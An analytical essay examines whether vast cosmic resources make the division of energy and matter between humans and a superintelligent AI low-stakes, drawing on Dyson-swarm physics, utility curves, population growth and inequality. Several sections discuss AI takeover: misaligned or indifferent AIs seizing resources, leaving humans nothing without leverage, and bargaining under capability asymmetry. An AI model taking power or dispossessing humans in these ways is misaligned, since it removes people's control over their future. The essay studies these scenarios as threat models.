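# Does cosmic abundance make the division of resources between humans and AI low-stakes?

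## What the argument from abundance claims

The argument from abundance concerns how humans and advanced AI might divide the energy and matter of space. Its supporters expect that resources will be so vast after advanced AI arrives that a tiny share would be enough for humans, and that an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving them this share. Some conclude that the division hardly matters. They have in mind a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, or all humans together, at nearly every task. It could build the equipment to harvest whole stars, and it might also be strong enough to settle the division by itself.

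The same reasoning can apply when all the parties are human. Eric Drexler (2018), in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, applied it to human rivals: if technology multiplied everyone's resources a thousandfold, fighting over them would look silly compared with cooperating. The blogger Scott Alexander raises the same thought about rich and poor in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. After an AI boom, even a little redistribution might let the poor live in luxury, though Alexander still finds something wrong with a few immortal trillionaires owning most of the cosmos. The argument needs more steps when one party is a superintelligence, because human rivals have broadly similar needs and usually have some use for each other, while a superintelligence may have no use for humans.

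### The five premises

The *human share* is the fraction of all usable energy and matter that humans control or that is used for their benefit. The strongest form of the argument is as follows.

1. Usable energy and matter exceed what humans use today by many orders of magnitude (successive factors of ten).
2. A tiny human share would give humans nearly all that they could want from resources.
3. Granting that share would cost an AI a negligible fraction of what it could otherwise have.
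4. An AI with the power to refuse would therefore grant the share, either because it cares slightly about humans or because it has come to an agreement with them.
5. The share would last.

Therefore the division of resources between humans and AI is low-stakes.

The premise about quantity is the least controversial. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, estimates that about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light falls on Earth. A *Dyson swarm*, a set of solar collectors around the Sun, would capture most of the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars.

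Whether a tiny share would satisfy humans depends on how the value of resources changes as people get more of them. Under *diminishing returns*, each added unit is worth less to its owner than the one before. Drexler's later essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (AI Prospects, 2024) uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling has the same value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler observes that most people would care much more about doubling what they have now than about doubling an enormous windfall.

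However, diminishing returns are not quite enough to support the second premise. Drexler's scale is logarithmic, so value has no upper limit and each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Someone with a billionth of the total would need about thirty more doublings to hold all of it. For a tiny share to give people nearly all they could want, their wants must also be *satiable*, meaning that a limited amount of resources can nearly fulfil them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a formula with this property. If humans hold a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are when humans hold them. The payoff can never exceed 1. If *s* were 5 billion, a share of one billionth would give humans 99.3% of that maximum.

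An AI's goals can be satiable too. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine a digital mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. Goals are *insatiable* if more resources always help to fulfill them further. Bostrom's well-known example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI probably has *linear returns*, meaning that twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much to it at any scale.

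Linear returns make the word "negligible" in the third premise ambiguous. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is a negligible fraction, but it is also ten galaxies, or about a trillion stars. An AI that budgets by fractions would hardly notice the loss, while one that considers what else it could do with those stars might consider the loss large. The premise is true of fractions, but the step to the fourth premise assumes that the AI chooses by fractions.

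How much an AI would give up also depends on what humans receive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive, or even preserving Earth, would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. Keeping people only as *uploads*, minds run as software from scans of their brains, might take about a trillionth. But Greenblatt counts uploading someone against their will as killing them, and many people may refuse this option even though it uses the fewest resources.

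The last premise, that the share would last, is easy to overlook because the other premises are about dividing resources once. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of resources. They think it is easier to describe such an outcome than to keep it stable once digital minds outnumber and outpace the humans it protects.

### Size alone, and size with a motive

Some optimists skip the fourth premise. Yudkowsky says that "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so big. The statement he quotes and attacks relies only on size, and expressly rejects the idea that anyone could make an AI care about people. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said in a keynote that AIs will realize that most resources are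 in space, not in Earth's thin film of life. This supports the first premise but doesn't imply that humans will get a share.

Yudkowsky replies that a billionaire does not hand strangers $77 merely because the sum is a tiny part of a fortune. Mohseni makes the same point with a model in which an AI does not need humans, does not care about them and has nothing to fear from them. If the AI produces κ units of whatever it values from each unit of resources, and humans hold the share *x*, its total is κ(1 − *x*), which is greatest when *x* is zero. Raising κ, the AI's capability, does not change this, and neither would enlarging the stock of resources. According to Mohseni, growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy humans but gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy them.

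The argument from size can be repaired without assuming that the AI cares about humans, but only by adding an assumption about its goals. If those goals are satiable and the AI can fulfil them without Earth, it has little to gain from taking what humans have. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites as a defender of this side, argues that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. The assumption would have to hold for every AI powerful enough to take Earth's resources, since a single insatiable one could take them. The economics writer Noah Smith offers a more practical variant, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025). He accepts that humans and AIs have a conflict of interest, and proposes to reduce their competition for the same scarce things by speeding up the development of space, which is far less hostile to robots and computers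 than to people.

The more careful version of the argument adds *slight care*, meaning enough concern for humans that an AI would give up about a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for them. Greenblatt defends this version, as does Vladimir Nesov (2025) in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Nesov calls minimal alignment (alignment is the fit between an AI's goals and human ones) a necessary premise, and expects an AI with even a slight regard for human welfare to give people a good life using a tiny fraction of the total resources. Words like "care" and "want" can describe what an AI reliably does, as they do in Mohseni's model, without implying feelings.

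Yudkowsky objects that if an AI cares about humans, the size of the Solar System does not matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, and that is a small part of the sunlight falling on Earth alone. The objection is right about an AI that cares a good deal, but size does matter if the AI cares only slightly. The larger the total resources, the smaller the fraction that human survival requires, and the less an AI has to care to provide it. This assumes that the amount the AI is willing to give up grows with its total resources, and abundance cannot make an AI care in the first place. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about whether an AI would care even slightly, which Christiano thinks is quite plausible.

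Part of the disagreement comes from the word *misaligned*, which covers any AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses it to mean an AI that gives human welfare no weight. Greenblatt uses it to mean AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other group of humans controls, which can include AIs that care a little about keeping people alive. In Mohseni's model, alignment is a quantity between 0 and 1. Two people can therefore agree that a superintelligence will be misaligned and still disagree about whether humans would get anything from it.

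The other way humans could get a share is by agreement, which does not require the AI to care about them. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc for paperclips and can either buy it from the humans who own it or steal it. Thompson finds that the AI will often buy, or take only part of what humans produce. The worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival, and the AI is too short-sighted to value what they would produce later.

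Thompson's account offers a real alternative to slight care, but it depends little on the size of space. In this account, humans' output or their ability to punish protects them. Mohseni calls such protection *leverage*, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to impose a loss on it. The wealth that makes it easy for an AI to grant humans a share may even weaken their leverage, because a given loss matters less to an AI the more it can produce.

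Abundance helps a bargain in one situation, when the parties do not yet know who will end up stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance to share power, since each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them. That preference follows from diminishing returns to resources, and a party with linear returns would be indifferent. The agreement also has to come early, because a side that has already won no longer has a reason to share.

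### Low-stakes for whom

Calling the division "low-stakes" could mean that it matters little to humans, to the AI, or from an impartial point of view. Each of these claims needs different premises.

The argument makes either a modest or an ambitious claim about humans. The modest claim is that people who already hold a tiny share securely would gain little from a larger one. This needs only the first two premises, about how many resources there are and how much a small share can provide. The ambitious claim is that humans have little to lose however the resources are divided. This also requires that an AI grant humans the share and that the share last. Evidence that a billionth of the reachable universe would make everyone rich supports the modest claim but not the ambitious one, because an AI that could spare a billionth could still give humans nothing.

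Even the modest claim depends on which humans it covers. Someone alive today, with ordinary wants and perhaps a much longer life, could do very well on a tiny share of the resources, but their distant descendants might not. Nesov points out that a small allotment limits how far any individual could grow towards the level of the AIs in charge, and how long people and civilizations could last after the stars have burned out, when stored resources begin to run down.

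The stakes are low for the AI if giving humans a large enough share is a negligible loss by the AI's own measure. The first three premises are enough to show this if the AI measures its losses as a fraction of all resources. This alone doesn't make the stakes low for humans, because the billionth that the AI would hardly miss is everything they have. Low stakes for the AI matter to humans only because they support the fourth premise, by making it more likely that a weak motive would be enough for the AI to give up that share.

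The impartial reading concerns how good the future is overall, whoever holds the resources. None of the five premises bears on that directly, because they are about the tiny share that humans would receive, and nearly all the value at issue depends on what happens to the rest. The first premise even counts against the conclusion, because the more resources there are, the more depends on how their owner uses them. Showing that the division is low-stakes in this sense requires a sixth premise, that an AI would use the rest about as well as humans would.

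Greenblatt and Nesov both think humans may well survive on a small share, but neither accepts the argument from abundance. Greenblatt expects a takeover by misaligned AIs to make the future much less good even if nobody dies, and Nesov counts almost all of the reachable universe as lost to humanity. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01% of resources, scores almost perfectly by utilitarian standards, but only because the other 99.99% goes to *super-beneficiaries*, beings that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. An AI that turned the galaxies into paperclips could leave humans the same 0.01%, and they would live just as well, but the universe would contain almost nothing else of value.

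## How much energy and matter there is to divide

We can test the first premise of the argument from abundance by adding up sources of power. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts today, or 2,500 watts for each of 8 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a lower figure of 1.2 × 10^13 watts, but the difference is tiny compared with the gaps between the rows below. The figures for sunlight on Earth, the Milky Way and the reachable universe are Ord's.

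| Source | Power (watts) | Multiple of present human use | Travel time at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human use today | 2 × 10^13 | 1 | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 10,000 | |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 19 trillion | 8 minutes |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^24 | up to about 75,000 years |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 2 × 10^33 | 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies |

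Beyond Earth, each step multiplies the total by a billion or more. These power figures come from astronomical observation, though the last is a rough estimate because nobody knows how many faint galaxies there are. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, most of them much dimmer than the Milky Way.

Starlight may be a poor measure of the energy an advanced civilization could use. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilization that could harness this process would get over fifty times as much energy from the same matter, and it might want the Sun's mass as well as its light. But 98% of all matter is dark matter or gas spread thinly between the galaxies, and it may be impossible to use. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) estimates that the Solar System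 has 2.8 × 10^28 kg of heavy elements available for building. That is over 4,000 times the mass of Earth, but nearly all of it is inside the Sun.

### What a share of the Sun gives each person

The Sun's output alone is enough to test the claim that even a tiny share of cosmic resources would give each person a lot. The next table divides various shares of that output equally among 8 billion people.

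| Share of the Sun's output | Watts per person | Multiple of today's use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.8 trillion | about 2 billion |
| A millionth | 48 billion | about 20 million |
| A billionth | 48 million | about 20,000 |
| A trillionth | 48,000 | about 20 |

This is arithmetic on measured quantities, and it strongly supports the first premise. But the smallest share, a trillionth of the Sun's output, is only about a five-hundredth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. It could not replace that sunlight, though it would increase everyone's energy use twentyfold if Earth still got its ordinary daylight. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice what Earth receives.

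The table also uses a fixed population of 8 billion. Four doublings of that population would use up most of the gain from a trillionth, and fourteen would use up most of the gain from a billionth.

How many people a star can support depends heavily on whether they are biological or simulated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposes that an average star could sustain about 10 billion biological humans. He also cites an estimate that a star's resources could power 10^42 computer operations per second, and takes 10^17 per second as enough to simulate a human brain. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^25 simulated people per star, a million billion times the biological figure. The larger number depends on molecular nanotechnology that nobody has built, and on the assumption that a simulated brain would be a person.

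### Collecting the Sun's output

Capturing most of the Sun's light would require a Dyson swarm. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), physicist Freeman Dyson first wrote of a "spherical shell" in 1960 but soon explained that he meant a swarm of separate collectors. A solid shell probably can't be built. *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025) calculates that a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would need a material with about seven times the strength-to-weight ratio of graphene, one of the strongest known materials, and that a thin shell would tend to buckle.

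The collectors in a swarm orbit independently, so they don't bear such loads, but they can collide. *Dust to Dust* (2026) finds that a complete swarm on random orbits would destroy itself almost at once if nobody tended it. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests reducing collisions by stacking the orbits in parallel planes. A swarm therefore looks physically possible, but it would need a careful layout and probably constant steering.

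The best-known estimate of the construction time is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it is made into more collectors. These beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured energy arrives in usable form, that a tenth of this goes into launching material, that half of the planet is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Because growth is exponential, the machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and do most of the work in the last four.

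A blogger, thequantummilkman, objects in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the plan ignores waste heat. Near the end, much of the Sun's power would flow into one small planet, which can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates at most σ*AT*^4 watts, where σ is a physical constant. To radiate the Sun's entire output, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin, but the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000. If the surface had to stay below 2,000 kelvin, roughly where Mercury's rock and iron melt, the same formula implies that disassembly would take about 850 years.

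The objection seems right about this design, but much lighter collectors would largely avoid it. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh almost 4 kg per square metre, while *Slysh haloes* (2026) gives 1 to 10 grams per square metre for present-day solar-sail membranes. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* calculates that a complete swarm at Earth's distance would need a mass of at least about 2 × 10^20 kg, because sunlight would push anything lighter out of orbit. That is less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass, and lifting it at 2,000 kelvin would take under a year. Real collectors would weigh more than this minimum because they would need extra equipment to convert and transmit power.

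A small human share would not require a complete swarm. Even with Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy design, collectors that caught a billionth of the Sun's output would weigh about 1.7 × 10^14 kg, slightly less than Halley's Comet. They would still cover an area almost as large as Asia.

The figure of 31 years is therefore much less certain than the figure for the Sun's output. It depends on fully automated mining and manufacturing on another planet, which nobody has tried. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method "exploratory engineering", meaning the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. They say it is much easier to show that such machines are possible than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build them.

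### What limits the total

Most of the visible universe is permanently out of reach because nothing travels faster than light and the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord calculates that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away. These make up less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe.

Slower travel sharply reduces the total, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, while probes launched at 50% could reach only 116 million. The 4 billion figure is well below Ord's 20 billion, mainly because they count only bright galaxies, but also because their probes coast and lose speed as space expands.

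"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours of the Sun's energy output. This assumes that a 30-gram machine could land in another galaxy and build copies of itself from local material. If the machine weighed 500 tons, the launches would take about 750 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, depending on the type of rocket.

The expansion of the universe keeps shrinking the part that can be reached. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year, or one in five billion, move out of reach. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. How much these losses would matter to an AI depends on its goals.

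These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density, which is now in some doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, and its results suggest that dark energy is weakening. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) combines these results with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and finds a departure from constant density of about three standard deviations, less than physicists usually require for a discovery. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is convinced by the result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou thinks the DESI team has misinterpreted its data.

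If dark energy weakened only a little, Ord's conclusions would change little. If it weakened enough for the expansion of the universe to stop accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on the number of reachable galaxies. The universe might even collapse eventually, and the limit would then be the time left before the collapse. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) includes one such model fitted to the data. None of these outcomes would change the figures for the Sun.

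Thermodynamics limits what anyone can do with the energy they collect. For uploads and AIs, the most important limit may be Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space today, could in theory erase about 110 times as many bits per unit of energy as one at room temperature. Ord adds that space will keep cooling as it expands. In 500 billion years, the same energy might allow a trillion times as much computing as today. But this is an upper limit, because working hardware may be impossible at such temperatures, and other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help.

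Cold computing also uses a lot of matter. A radiator at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area to shed the same heat. According to *Slysh haloes*, running cold computers on the full output of a bright star would take thin film with about half the mass of Jupiter. That is many times the mass of all the Solar System's rocky planets, so builders computing this way could run short of accessible matter before they ran short of sunlight.

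Other civilizations could also reduce the total. Bostrom bases his estimates on the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10^13 stars, and notes that the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled part of it first. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilization starting in any of millions of galaxies would have had time to reach the Milky Way by now, yet astronomers see no sign of one. This is some evidence that expanding civilizations are rare in our part of the universe, but weaker evidence about distant civilizations. Ord points out that if a civilization expanded at close to the speed of light, its first visible signs would reach Earth only shortly before its probes did.

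### When the resources would arrive

The largest quantities of resources would also take the longest to reach. Ord finds that even at the speed of light, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and about 100 billion to reach 99% of them. Only a minority, about 2 billion, are close enough for a probe to get there and send back a signal before the expansion of the universe cuts them off. The owner of a more distant galaxy would have to go there, or care about what happened in it without ever learning the result.

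The size of a share therefore depends on the total being divided. A trillionth of the reachable universe's starlight equals the output of 100 million Suns, while a trillionth of the Sun's output is 48 kilowatts per person. Someone who lived for another thousand years could exchange signals or goods only with places less than 500 light-years away, a small part of the Milky Way. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling the stars. Even those people would depend at first on Earth and the Sun.

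Nearby resources could become usable much sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If so, people alive today might see large solar collectors in space, even if a complete swarm took centuries. Two agreements could therefore give humans the same fraction of the reachable universe but have very different results for people alive now, depending on whether that fraction included any of the Sun's light.

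## How much a small share would be worth to humans

A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would give each of 8 billion people about 2 billion times as much energy as people use now. The second premise of the argument from abundance is that a small share like this would give humans nearly all that they could want from resources. Shulman and Bostrom put a number on the claim by comparing three policies:

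- Policy A gives humans 100% of resources.
- Policy B gives super-beneficiaries 100%.
- Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) suggests that ordinary people may find an outcome where humans get 0.01% of the resources more than 90% as desirable as one where humans get everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer than it is today. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the earlier paper never explains how 0.01% of the resources would provide 90% of the value. The reason is presumably that people who already live very well gain little from having more, but the result depends enormously on how little they gain.

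The answer also depends on what "90% as desirable" means. On one definition, C is 90% as desirable as A if a person would be indifferent between getting C for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of staying at today's level.

### How the answer depends on the curve

Let *R* be total resources and *c* be the resources humans receive, both as multiples of what humans use today. Under policy A, *c* equals *R*, and under policy C, it equals *R*/10,000.

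Suppose first that value is logarithmic, so that *c* is worth log10(*c*). Today's level is then worth zero, and every tenfold increase adds 1. Policy A is worth log10(*R*) and policy C is worth log10(*R*) − 4, so C is worth a fraction 1 − 4/log10(*R*) of A. That fraction reaches 90% only when *R* is 10^40. The table also includes smaller shares, for which the 4 in the formula becomes 9 for a billionth and 12 for a trillionth.

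| Total to divide | *R* | Value of a 0.01% share | Value of a billionth | Value of a trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 1.9 × 10^13 | 70% | 32% | 10% |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 2 × 10^24 | 84% | 63% | 51% |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | 2 × 10^33 | 88% | 73% | 64% |
| Total needed for Shulman and Bostrom's figure | 10^40 | 90% | 78% | 70% |

Even the starlight of the reachable universe is 5 million times too small to reach 10^40. Black holes might provide fifty times as much energy, but that is still too little. The total passes 10^40 only if we count the digital minds that the energy could sustain. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by Bostrom and colleagues that the reachable stars could sustain about 10^58 digital human minds. That is about 10^48 for each person alive today, and C would then be worth 92%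 of A. But counting minds makes sense only for people who would want to use their share to run enormous numbers of them.

The answer is very different if value has a ceiling. If value is 1 − 1/*c*, today's level again counts as zero, but no amount of resources is worth more than 1. Ten times today's resources would provide 90% of the maximum. Even if only the Sun's output were divided, A and C would differ in value by less than one part in a billion, whereas with linear returns C is worth only 0.01% of A. A trillionth of the Sun's output would be worth about 95% as much as all of it.

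The second premise holds only if human wants level off early. A ceiling alone isn't enough, because people might approach it very slowly. The curve 1 − 1/*c*^0.05 also never exceeds 1, but on that curve 0.01% of the Sun's output is worth 84% as much as all of it, and a billionth is worth only about 50% as much as all of it.

### Whether human wants level off

A small share of cosmic resources could probably satisfy many human wants. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect that advanced AI could give people perfect health, extremely long lives, better minds and virtual experiences that nobody can have today. Most of these depend more on knowledge than on energy. AI Prospects also points to the growing importance of goods that people can share without using them up, such as information. But a small share would be enough for these wants only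 if humans received the technology along with the energy.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi argues that someone who had a thousand times their present wealth, and whose loved ones, like them, no longer aged or died, should be delighted even if other people owned galaxies. He asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy.

Drexler's observation that people care less about doubling a windfall than about doubling what they have now also suggests that value levels off faster than a logarithm. But AI Prospects adds that this depends on people's circumstances when they choose. Its argument concerns a single choice made from today's position, and people might choose differently if they made a series of smaller choices. Someone who had become used to a hundred million dollars might again want to double it. A small share could therefore seem almost as valuable as the whole to people now, but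 much less valuable to the same people after a few centuries.

Bostrom himself has expressed doubts about an early ceiling. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* cites his suggestion in *Astronomical Waste* that future people might discover new ways to live extremely well that use a lot of resources. This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, since both claims are tentative.

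One such possibility is faster thinking. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than human brains. At first, twice as much hardware would give an upload nearly twice as much experience per year, so the returns to hardware would be close to linear. But these gains would stop as hardware approached its maximum speed. On Bostrom's estimates of the computing power of a star and a human brain, a billionth of the Sun's output could run 8 billion uploads a million times faster than biological people. Faster thinking therefore gives little reason to want more than a billionth of the Sun's output.

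Other wants have no obvious limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that returns to selfish spending usually diminish quickly, but says selfish wants can coherently have linear returns. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies or have more galactic art than a rival. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers linear preferences reasonably likely, and gives the example of people who would spend everything on simulated copies of themselves.

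Such people could still get more out of a small share by pooling it. In the same example, each person values some shared good a thousand times less than copies of themselves, but gets a million times as much of it if everyone contributes, so they all end up a thousand times better off. Even with pooling, though, ten thousand times the resources would still be worth ten thousand times as much to them.

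How common such wants are may depend on culture. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom's account of a world of plenty reflects the values of academics in rich Western societies. People from other times and places might care more about honour, conquest or having many descendants. A small share could satisfy a wish for comfort much more easily than a wish for as many descendants as possible.

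Technology might also change what people want. Shulman and Bostrom note that boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure humans get from repeated experiences, and that the designers of digital minds could weaken these effects. If people could alter themselves in the same way, some might become content with very little, while others might remove the limits that make a small share enough for them now.

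The behaviour of the very rich offers some evidence about whether selfish wants level off, but it is hard to interpret. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If their selfish wants had levelled off, we might expect them to give much more. However, people can keep money invested without wanting to consume more, perhaps because they want to control a company or plan to give later. The low rate of giving therefore suggests that wealth doesn't automatically make people generous, but it is weaker evidence that their selfish wants never level off.

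Even a very weak linear want could dominate at this scale. Suppose someone has logarithmic wants for personal consumption and also cares slightly about a project with linear returns. Devoting an amount equal to today's resources to the project is worth only a millionth as much to them as a tenfold rise in personal consumption. With 2 billion times today's resources, they would still spend about 99.98% on the project, and C would be worth only about 0.01% as much to them as A. Forethought concludes more generally that the very rich would spend most of their resources on whatever has returns that diminish most slowly.

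For many people, that might be a moral project, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. But they wouldn't need to own the resources themselves if super-beneficiaries used the rest in ways they approved of.

Few people's wants seem to be like this. If C were worth only 0.01% of A to someone, they should turn down a guaranteed 2 billion times today's wealth for a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of owning everything and today's standard of living otherwise, but hardly anyone would. The second premise is therefore plausible for most people alive now, judged by their present wants. It is much less plausible for people who want to fill galaxies or who will have different wants after living for thousands of years.

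### More people on the same share

The calculations so far assume a constant population of 8 billion. If the population instead grew by 1% a year, then after about 2,150 years a share worth 2 billion times today's use would provide only as much per person as people use today (the natural logarithm of 2 billion divided by that of 1.01).

A larger share would not delay this for long. With all of the Sun's output instead of 0.01%, humans would gain only about 930 years, although they could support ten thousand times as many people at the end. Settling other stars would not solve the problem either. The starlight of the whole reachable universe would in theory be enough for about 7,700 years, but in that time nobody could travel more than 7,700 light-years, a short distance even within the Milky Way.

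Growth could continue for that long even though birth rates have fallen in most countries as they became richer. If some families kept having many children and passed on the habit, they would make up more and more of the population. Uploads could multiply much faster. If they doubled every year, they would use up the same 2 billion-fold gain in 31 years.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds could multiply freely and claim a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, the payment would fall below what a biological human needs to survive. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they have greater needs, and biological humans might qualify for the same reason. Extra payments would protect humans from an equal payment that was too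 small, but not if the number of people entitled to the extra grew without limit.

Shulman and Bostrom's answer is to limit reproduction. They ask readers to imagine that anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely introduce rules, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits or making parents put up enough money to meet each child's needs. They argue that, with digital minds, any society that guaranteed everyone an income would need such rules soon rather than in the very distant future.

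The rules might not have to be very strict for biological humans. If nobody ever died but each couple had only two children, the population would grow by roughly the same number of people each generation instead of by a constant percentage. Even if it grew by 8 billion people every thirty years, it would take about 60 billion years to use up a 2 billion-fold gain. The danger is exponential growth, which a limit of about two children per couple would prevent. People who value reproductive freedom might still object, and someone would have to enforce the limit for as long as the share was supposed to last.

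Another option is to divide the share once and let each family's descendants live on its portion. Large families would then dilute only their own wealth. The drawback is that a person's wealth would depend on how many children their ancestors had.

### Dividing the share among humans

The average is also a poor guide to how much any particular person would get. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would make human society extremely unequal. In the past, owners who bought more machines also needed more workers to run them, which raised wages and lowered the return on each machine. If robots could do all the work, owners would no longer need those workers. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and the people who saved the most and earned the best returns would keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

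They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for incomes in the United States today, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. After full automation, they expect the coefficient to reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, because they could no longer grow by putting cheap labour to better use.

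Their figures for American shareholdings show what this could mean for the second premise. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded stock held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. If people divided 0.01% of the Sun's output that unequally, the poorer half would still average about 40 million times today's energy use per person. They would average about 400 times today's use if people had a billionth of the Sun's output, and less than half of today's use if people had a trillionth.

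A large enough total can therefore make up for extreme inequality, as long as everyone owns something. But 42% of Americans own no stock, so they have no holdings that could grow. They would need wages, public support or charity.

Some people might still earn wages. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell questions the earlier essay's assumption that machines will fully replace labour. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning people want them partly because a human provides them. An audience might still pay to hear human musicians even if robots played just as well. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht also disputes the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero. But a few jobs of this kind would not necessarily support everyone who had no capital.

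Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, but they concede that it would slow growth and that owners would move their investments elsewhere unless countries worked together. Tom Holden makes a similar point about growth in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026). He argues that taxing capital lowers the economy's growth rate when production needs almost nothing but capital, whereas today such taxes affect only the level of output.

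Zvi thinks Trammell and Patel are trying to solve the wrong problem. He cares more about how much people have than about how equal they are, and argues that a very small tax could let everyone alive today live in luxury indefinitely. The second premise requires only a guaranteed minimum for everyone. Trammell and Patel themselves describe a flat consumption tax, returned to everyone in equal payments, that could fund this minimum without discouraging saving. The tax would not stop wealth from becoming concentrated, and Zvi agrees that great wealth can turn into political power, so the rich might be able to abolish the minimum.

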